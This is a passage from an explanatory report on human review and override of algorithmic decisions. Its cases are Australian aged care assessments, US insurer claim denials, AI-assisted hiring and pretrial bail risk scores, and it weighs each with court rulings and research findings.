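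A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials what the assessors were for, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, had already told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm does not replace assessors' input because it relies on them to document their advice first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is true, but an assessor's observation affects the funding only if the algorithm has an input for it.

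*DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials have also blamed assessors' entries for inappropriate results. Some entries will certainly be wrong, but an assessor who controls the answers and not the result has a reason to distort them. If she is convinced that someone needs level 5 and the software returns level 4, she can describe that person as slightly frailer and try again. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If it is common, the department will be refining its algorithm with distorted data.

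The best argument for forbidding overrides is that money for home care is limited. At the end of June 2026, over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors could raise classifications freely, people with a sympathetic assessor would gain at the expense of people with a strict one. This is a good reason to require a second signature and a written justification for each override, but a weaker reason to ban overrides. A ban also deprives the department of a record of where experienced clinicians think the algorithm goes wrong.

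### Reviews, the Ombudsman and the Senate

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By mid-2026 the department had received 989 such requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. It had finalised 606 of them by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
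|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59% of them. That rate is high, but, as with Michigan's fraud appeals, we can infer little from it about the decisions nobody challenged. Reviewers who have to apply the same rules can presumably correct wrong answers in an assessment but can't override the result of correct ones, so the changes may mostly reflect data errors. The government has since made clerical errors easier to fix. HelloCare (2026) called the earlier 90-day appeal for a data-entry mistake absurd.

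The priority algorithm has drawn complaints too. One family told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, that their mother faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite having a progressive neurological disease, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. People with other fast-moving illnesses still depend on the algorithm, or on officials adding another exception.

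In his report of 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found the department's administration of the system unreasonable. He said it had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them. The department had also failed to check whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. That finding gives some support to officials who distrust assessors' judgement, though those officials were responsible for checking the qualifications.

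The department replied that it had trialled the questions on 22,000 people and adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he described many of the algorithm's outcomes as inappropriate. But his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so his conclusions about law and administration are much firmer than any he could draw about the error rate.

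He recommended that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. EconoTimes reports that the department merely "noted" this. The department pointed to a narrower pathway, announced in July, that lets assessors refer complex cases to it. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

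The opposition had meanwhile tried to restore the override by law. A bill from Senator Anne Ruston would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate against the votes of the governing Labor party. Aged Care Insite reports that it then stalled when Labor moved to shut down debate. In November 2026 a Senate committee called for much the same change. Assessors can refer a case upwards but still cannot change the classification themselves.

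### Disability insurance

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for over half a million disabled people. In 2023 Bill Shorten, then the NDIS minister, promised that automation would not replace manual approval of their plans, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Software already generated a typical support package from a person's age, disability and level of function. An official could change the package and had to approve it.

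A later bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the NDIS. Computers have long made decisions that involve no evaluation, such as whether a form arrived before a deadline, but NDIS officials have to evaluate whether a support is reasonable and necessary for a particular person. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* considers the scheme's assessment reforms a closer parallel to the aged care tool than Robodebt is, because an aged care assessor still sits down with the person. That is a fair description of the process, but the interview can affect the size of the payment only as far as the scoring rules allow.

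### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas had tried something similar ten years earlier. Its Medicaid programme, which provides public health cover for people with low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her discretion to set their hours of help. The state then kept the visits but had an algorithm set the hours.

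The nurse worked through a long questionnaire. The algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and the state assigned each group a fixed number of hours of help. A change in a few answers could move someone into another group, and most of the other answers made no difference. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could not explain the cut and had no authority to reverse it.

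In a 2018 investigation for The Verge, Colin Lecher reported that the software company that implemented the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error led to wrong calculations for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. Both were plain mistakes that someone with access to the code and the specification could have checked. It took a lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas to reveal them, because neither the nurses nor the people they assessed could see how the calculation worked.

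An assessor recorded on the questionnaire that a man had no foot problems, which was accurate but misleading because his foot had been amputated. A nurse with authority over his care hours would have dealt with this quickly.

American constitutional law gives people in this position some protection. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, points out that in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court required the government to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before cutting off their benefits. But a hearing is of little use if the official can't explain how the algorithm produced its number.

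The Contrarian correctly says that a court struck the Arkansas algorithm down, but the court did so on procedural grounds. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting several recipients from the cuts, and in 2018 a trial judge invalidated the rule because the state had not given proper public notice. Neither court held that a nurse must be able to override an algorithm. The state could adopt another formula if it followed the right procedure, and it later moved to a different assessment system.

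### Doctors who sign denials

The Australian assessors and the Arkansas nurses had met the person but lacked the authority to act on what they saw. Doctors who work for American health insurers have the authority to approve a treatment, but they have usually never met the patient and may have no time to read the file. State rules and insurance contracts commonly require one of these doctors to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay on the grounds that a treatment was not medically necessary.

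In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna whose name is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, together with the diagnoses for which it considered each one justified. Software compared the codes on a claim with this list. If they didn't match, the claim went into a queue, and a doctor could reject a whole batch with one signature and without opening the patients' records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

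300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Spending five minutes on each file would have taken the doctors 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over those two months. Many of the claims involved small sums, so such a review could have cost Cigna more than it saved by denying them. Like the Australian government with its smaller benefit discrepancies, Cigna could make money on these cases only with almost no human review.

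Cigna called the report misleading. It said that PxDx was a simple matching tool and not AI, that it covered common, low-cost procedures, and that it sped up payment to doctors. It added that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. These points fairly correct the idea that a machine withheld treatment, but a patient could still get the bill. Matching two codes also does not settle medical necessity, which depends on the patient's history, and the doctors had not opened the patient's file. ProPublica reported that Cigna estimated only 5% of patients would appeal.

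### A predicted discharge date

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. The software made each estimate by comparing the patient with past patients. The patients it assessed had private plans under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people.

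In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died filed a class action. They allege that UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict to cut off care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary, and that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They treat this figure as the tool's error rate, although they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that its medical staff, not the tool, make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

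The news site STAT reported that managers expected naviHealth's employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a stay predicted to last 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Predictions for individual patients are far less accurate than that, so an employee could consistently meet such a target only by fitting the care to the prediction. The predictions would then look accurate in the records because staff had ended the stays to match them.

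A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its review process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but the figures don't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of other changes.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's coverage standards. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken the promise. A year earlier, Medicare had told insurers that they could use an algorithm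 to help predict a length of stay, but could not end a stay on the basis of the prediction alone.

### Paying reviewers from what they save

On 1 January 2026, Medicare began a trial called WISeR in six states. It covers certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes for wounds and some nerve stimulators. Private contractors use AI to screen requests for these services before treatment, or claims for them before payment. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request or claim. The contractors receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality measures.

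The Contrarian describes this as paying contractors from the savings their denials produce. An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 and the contractor keeps 10% of what it saves. Approving the treatment earns it nothing, and a denial that stands earns it $1,000. If 10% of wrongly refused patients appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, then 8% of wrongful denials are reversed:

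expected income from a wrongful denial = $1,000 × (1 − 0.08) = $920

When a careful clinician spends 20 minutes on a file and finds that the treatment is justified, the contractor loses her time and $920. She may be on a fixed salary and receive none of the savings from denials, but her employer can still decide how many files she gets each day, which denials a supervisor double-checks and whose contract it renews.

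To remove the incentive in this example, Medicare would need to fine the contractor at least $920 ÷ 0.08 = $11,500 for each reversed denial, because only 8% of wrongful denials are reversed. That is more than the treatment costs. Auditing a random sample of denials would allow a smaller fine, because it would catch errors that patients never appeal. WISeR's quality adjustment also weakens the incentive, but whether it is large enough depends on how many wrongful denials it detects.

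Traditional Medicare has an incentive problem of its own, because it usually pays doctors and suppliers for each service, so they earn more by providing more. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to over $10 billion in 2024, far faster than the number of wounds could plausibly have grown, so some screening is easy to justify. Paying contractors a flat fee per case would avoid rewarding refusals, though they would still gain by rushing. To show whether WISeR works, Medicare would have to report how many denied requests an independent clinician would have approved, as well as any fall in spending, because wrongful denials save money too.

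### California's rule for insurers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies when a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software to review whether care is medically necessary, so it makes no difference whether Cigna's matching tool counts as AI. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. They must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

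The software must also use the individual patient's information and may not rely solely on group data. This would rule out ending a nursing home stay only because similar patients went home after 17 days. State regulators may inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically review how well the tools perform.

The act specifies who must decide and what they must consider, but it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a doctor may sign in a day. A doctor who rejects 50 claims at once has plainly not considered 50 medical histories, so batch denials would be hard to defend. A breach would be harder to prove if the doctor opened each file for 30 seconds and agreed with the software every time. The regulator would need the insurer's logs of how long each file was open and how often its doctors disagreed with the software.

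The act also leaves out many patients. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal rules govern the private Medicare plans in the nH Predict case.

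## Screening and interviewing job applicants

Rejected job applicants often know even less about the decision than patients whose insurer refuses to pay, because employers rarely have to give them a reason. Surveys have found that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. A manager who interviews the last five candidates may think she made the decision, even if software rejected 200 others before she saw any names.

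### From a recording to a rejection

A call centre that automates its hiring might use software for four steps:

| Step | Kind of task | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the interview | Perception | The transcript against the recording |
| Extracting qualifications | Mostly perception | The extracted facts against the CV |
| Scoring how well the applicant fits | Judgement, or prediction of a social outcome | The stated reasons, but not future performance |
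| Rejecting the applicant | Replaces a manager's discretion | Whether the cut-off makes sense for this job and person |

A mistake in the first two steps is easy to correct if somebody checks. Jill Hughes, one of the people suing the software company Workday, says that some employers told her she did not meet a job's minimum requirements when she did, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. If she is right, anyone with her CV and the job advert could have found the error. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes experiments in which human checks reduced unsupported content in résumés but did not remove every subtle error.

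Scoring applicants is harder to check than extracting facts from their applications. Software can correctly find an 18-month gap in an applicant's work history, but she may have been ill, raising a child or travelling. Marking her down for the gap requires a judgement about how it bears on her suitability.

Software can also reject people without an explicit rule for doing so. If it ranks 300 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, it has in effect rejected the other 280 people.

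### Why job performance is hard to learn

Developers who want to predict job performance have to learn from records of past employees, which leave out everyone the company turned down. This can make a good test look useless. Suppose a company usually hires people with high test scores, and takes someone with a low score only if she is outstanding at interview. Its low-scoring employees are much better than most low scorers, and may perform as well as its high-scoring ones. In that case, a developer with only these records would conclude that the test predicts nothing, even if it predicts performance well among all applicants.

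Companies often measure the performance of the people they hire by their managers' annual reviews. These reviews are only a proxy for performance, and software trained on them learns the managers' opinions as well as the quality of the employees' work. If managers give lower ratings to people who leave promptly at five to collect their children, the software may learn to avoid similar applicants.

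Employers with simple, repetitive jobs can use other measures, such as calls handled per hour or how long people stay. These do not depend on a manager's opinion, though people also leave good employers for reasons unrelated to their ability.

### Managers who overrule a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used how long hires stayed in the job to study what happens when managers overrule a test. Their data came from 15 companies hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Human resources managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

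The typical employee stayed only 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training, so turnover was expensive. Because the companies introduced the test at different sites at different times, the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Employees hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

A manager might overrule the test because she knows something it doesn't, or because she is biased or mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues represent what she is trying to maximise like this:

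value to the manager = (1 − k) × value to the company + k × her own preference

Here k runs from 0 to 1. A manager with k = 0 wants what the company wants, and departs from the test only when she has better information. A higher k can mean favouritism or honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in her ability to read people. Both good information and a high k lead to more exceptions, so counting exceptions doesn't reveal the reason for them. But if good information were the main reason, managers who made more exceptions should have hired better employees.

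For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant in the same pool who was not hired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool to get the exception rate. For example, suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant has been hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%.

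The average rate was 22% across 445 managers and 91,000 hires. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time.

The study was observational, and the companies' data did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants whom a manager hired after every green had turned her down. The researchers therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but the company hired in a later month. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison gives some indication of how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but only for those the company eventually hired.

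The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, as would be expected if the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. However, they had output figures for about a quarter of the hires, and the estimates were imprecise.

For jobs like these, the results support letting managers override but limiting how often they do, and telling them how their exceptions turned out. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that some managers may have valuable private information, which may matter more in jobs that involve skilled work or teamwork.

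### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Software can also gather information about applicants and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

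The voice agent converted the applicant's speech to text, used a language model to compose a reply, and converted the reply to speech. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would decide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

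| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Few of the firm's recruiters expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted they would be more likely to.

Among people who started the job, 82% stayed for a month whether they had been interviewed by the AI (2,172 of 2,653) or a human (626 of 763). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay, but the paper it covers gives that figure for people who accepted an offer, not those who started. The AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely to stay as those interviewed by a human. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised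 *Voice AI in Firms*, also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI was more thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough, whereas the AI ended about 7% early for this reason. Some of the extra offers may therefore have gone to applicants whom a recruiter would have rejected during the call.

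Part of the improvement may not be due to AI. Recruiters evaluated the interviews they had conducted themselves, while the AI's interviews went to a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant. Having one person interview and another decide might also have helped, but the experiment had no group to test this.

About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical failures affected another 7%. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as their own, which offsets some of the time saved.

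Letting applicants choose their interviewer allows those who dislike the AI to avoid it. When applicants had the choice, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. A 2026 study with the same firm, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, found that offering the choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants but hurt less experienced ones.

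Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment, but he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance and the firm had no role in the analysis. Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured jobs. For those jobs, the experiment supports having a human assess the applicant after the AI interview, with a full recording available and no AI score.

### Following a biased recommendation

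Reviewers are less able to judge applicants independently when software recommends whom to choose. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to select job applicants for interview from sets of résumés, with or without an AI's recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control how strongly it favoured one racial group among equally qualified applicants. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people selected applicants from different groups at equal rates without the AI, but with a biased AI they picked applicants from the favoured group up to 90% of the time.

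The simulated bias was plausible. *BiasLab* cites an earlier study by Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, in which language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Wilson's participants followed the software too much, while Hoffman's managers overruled it too often. These results are compatible because the managers had met the applicants and formed their own opinions, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose between equally good résumés and lost nothing by taking the AI's advice. Wilson's participants also could not have caught the bias by reading more carefully, because it was visible only across many cases, as with Amsterdam's welfare flags.

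Recruiters can record their own choice before they see the AI's, but this precaution works less well if the AI has already influenced what they are looking for. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed recruiting professionals who used generative AI and found that these professionals let it shape their scoring criteria and candidate summaries without recognising its influence.

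An employer can hide a recommendation from some recruiters to measure how much it changes decisions. One of the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025) used this design. Every applicant completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report on it.

### When software should withhold a decision

An applicant who doesn't mention handling an angry customer may still be good at it. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested ways for interview software to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of poor practice, and to defer when it has too little information.

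He used a language model to write answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some answers showed the skill, some showed bad practice, and others left out the information needed to decide. Each answer had three wordings. The simplest method scored the answer from 1 to 4 on each of three criteria and deferred if the average was in the middle. Another method labelled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient.

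The strictest method rejected an applicant only if it could quote negative evidence from the answer, and advanced one only if it could quote positive evidence on all three criteria. It also deferred if equivalent wordings of the same answer led to different results. In the final test, on 216 answers, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Answers it decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
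|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Labels and quotations | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| Labels, quotations and consistent wording | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The simplest method disagreed with the reference least often, partly because it left more of the answers undecided. The wording check withheld 11 more decisions, but 10 of those had agreed with the reference, so it mostly created work. Seven of the nine disagreements for the evidence labels came from answers written to leave something out, where a human interviewer could ask another question.

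These figures are weak evidence about real hiring, because no real applicants took part and the same family of AI models wrote the answers and made most of the annotations behind the reference decisions. Alsayed presents the work as a method for examining the trade-off and does not claim that it improves hiring.

At the strictest method's rate, an employer with 1,000 applicants would follow up about 150 by hand. That is manageable, but the software would decide the other 850 cases. In the EU, the limits on solely automated decisions would apply if it rejected any of those applicants without human involvement.

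### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, applied for about 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools scored and ranked applicants and rejected some automatically, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. They say this had a disparate impact, meaning that, intentionally or not, it disproportionately excluded protected groups, including Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people.

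A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. If 100 employers decide independently and each gives an applicant a 2% chance, the probability that all of them reject him is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

With a 5% chance at each, it falls to 0.6%. But if the employers rely on similar scores from the same software, their decisions are not independent, and an applicant with a low score can be rejected for one job after another. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs will need data on how often the software passed people from different groups.

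Workday says the claims are false. It told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". It also says that the software considers only qualifications and that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups. The claim about control may be true in the sense that each customer chooses how to set up the software, but a manager who sets a cut-off in advance has not considered the applicants it later rejects.

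Montgomery (2026) argues in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that a reviewer who sees only the finished recommendation, in a system built for speed, may have no practical choice but to approve it. This is a fair general criticism of Workday's defence, but nobody has yet established in court how its customers' staff used the recommendations.

In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally and ruled that it was not an employment agency. She let the rest of the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent because employers had handed it part of their hiring. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

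Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 decided which of the later claims could stay in the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She held that California law could apply because Workday had allegedly run the screening from its headquarters there.

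She also allowed the claim that the software used gaps in people's work history as a proxy for disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, whether people reviewed the rejections, or whether Workday is liable.

### The UK regulator's review

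In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office asked a selection of employers about automated decisions in recruitment. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the regulator found significant benefits, especially in the early stages of hiring, but also found that employers needed to involve humans more consistently, tell applicants more and monitor better for bias. Because the regulator spoke only to selected employers, its findings do not show how common these problems are.

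In its draft guidance, the regulator urges caution about letting software make the final decision instead of only analysing the applicant's information. A link to the software company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough to tell applicants that software is making decisions about them. The regulator also expects monthly bias reviews, which could reveal the kind of pattern that Wilson's participants could not see in a single choice.

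### The employers' case for automation

Employers have more applications than their staff can read carefully. In the PSG experiment, 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications, about 1,400 each in three months. At that volume, the realistic alternative to software is often a recruiter who skims. But volume is a better reason to automate interviews than rejections, because the AI in that experiment interviewed over 40,000 applicants while recruiters still made the decisions.

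Employers also say that software treats applicants consistently. The interviews support this, since the AI covered more of the required topics than the recruiters did. But consistency does not help if the score is biased, because the software then repeats the error for every applicant and at every employer that uses it.

Employers' best argument for using software is probably that managers are biased. Hoffman's results suggest that managers' preferences or mistakes cost companies money, and field experiments with fictitious CVs have repeatedly found that real employers discriminate by race. In the PSG survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human, though only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. Wilson's participants chose evenly without AI, but they knew they were in a study and weren't hiring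 anyone. Software could therefore reduce discrimination at one company and increase it at another, depending on how biased the managers were to begin with.

Employers have a further reason to offer human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. But a reviewer who approved every rejection might improve the employer's reputation just as much. An employer that wants to know whether the review works should count how many rejections its managers reverse and track how well the applicants hired as a result do in the job.

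## Bail decisions with a risk score

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025).

A bail judge decides what happens to a defendant between arrest and trial, before a court has found them guilty. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public in the meantime, so the judge must predict what each defendant would do if released. She usually has a few minutes to decide, and in many American courts she also sees a risk score. She can overrule the score, just as the hiring managers could overrule the green, yellow or red rating they saw for each applicant.

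If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may read about it in the newspapers, but a needless detention leaves no such evidence of a mistake. McKay points out that this may make judges harsher. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. Its designers, at a foundation set up by Laura and John Arnold, derived the weights from 750,000 past cases, according to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. They published the resulting points, which are whole numbers that a clerk can add up. Here is how the tool would score an invented defendant accused of theft:

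| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Missed one court date last year | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

The tool also flags some defendants as more likely to be arrested for violence. The county looks up the two scores in a matrix to get a recommendation. One county might recommend release with monthly check-ins for a 4 and a 5, and another might recommend something stricter for the same scores.

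### COMPAS and a formula with two facts

COMPAS, a commercial product from a company now called Equivant, comes with a 137-item questionnaire. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right about 55% of the time.

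The company replied that its risk score used only a handful of the 137 items, which makes the tie less surprising but doesn't reflect well on the product. The scores in the test date from 2013 and 2014, but later reviews still find similarly modest accuracy for tools of this kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to misconduct had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking.

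Very few of these studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it scores at 10% risk later commit misconduct. A judge needs calibration at least as much as a good ranking, because she cannot tell from a correct ranking whether "high risk" means a 15% chance or a 50% chance.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the same Florida data for racial bias. Among defendants whom police did not arrest again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. COMPAS's developer answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Both claims were largely accurate. If one group has a higher recorded re-arrest rate, a tool calibrated in this way gives high scores to a larger share of its members, including a larger share of those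 who are not arrested again.

Both sides measured the tool against re-arrest, which is only a proxy for crime. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and police catch 60% of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 12% and 6%. A model trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and its ratings will look accurate when tested against the same kind of records.

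Missed court dates depend less than arrests do on where police patrol, but they are only a proxy for flight. A defendant who fled the state and one whose bus was late look the same in the records, although a text reminder might have been enough to get the second to court.

### The case for automation, and the outcomes nobody sees

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for automated bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine learning model on arrests in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. In their simulations, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. The city could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed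 court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

To get these numbers, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes, since the data cannot show how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. They could not safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed him for a good reason that is missing from the data.

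One of their solutions relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court. A stricter judge, with 100 similar defendants, releases 80, and 10 miss court. The algorithm then chooses ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are already known. If five of those ten had missed court, the algorithm is left with 80 released defendants, 7 of whom missed court, which is better than the stricter judge's 10.

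The method works only for making a lenient judge stricter. The headline figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They then tested how wrong the estimates could be before the gains disappeared.

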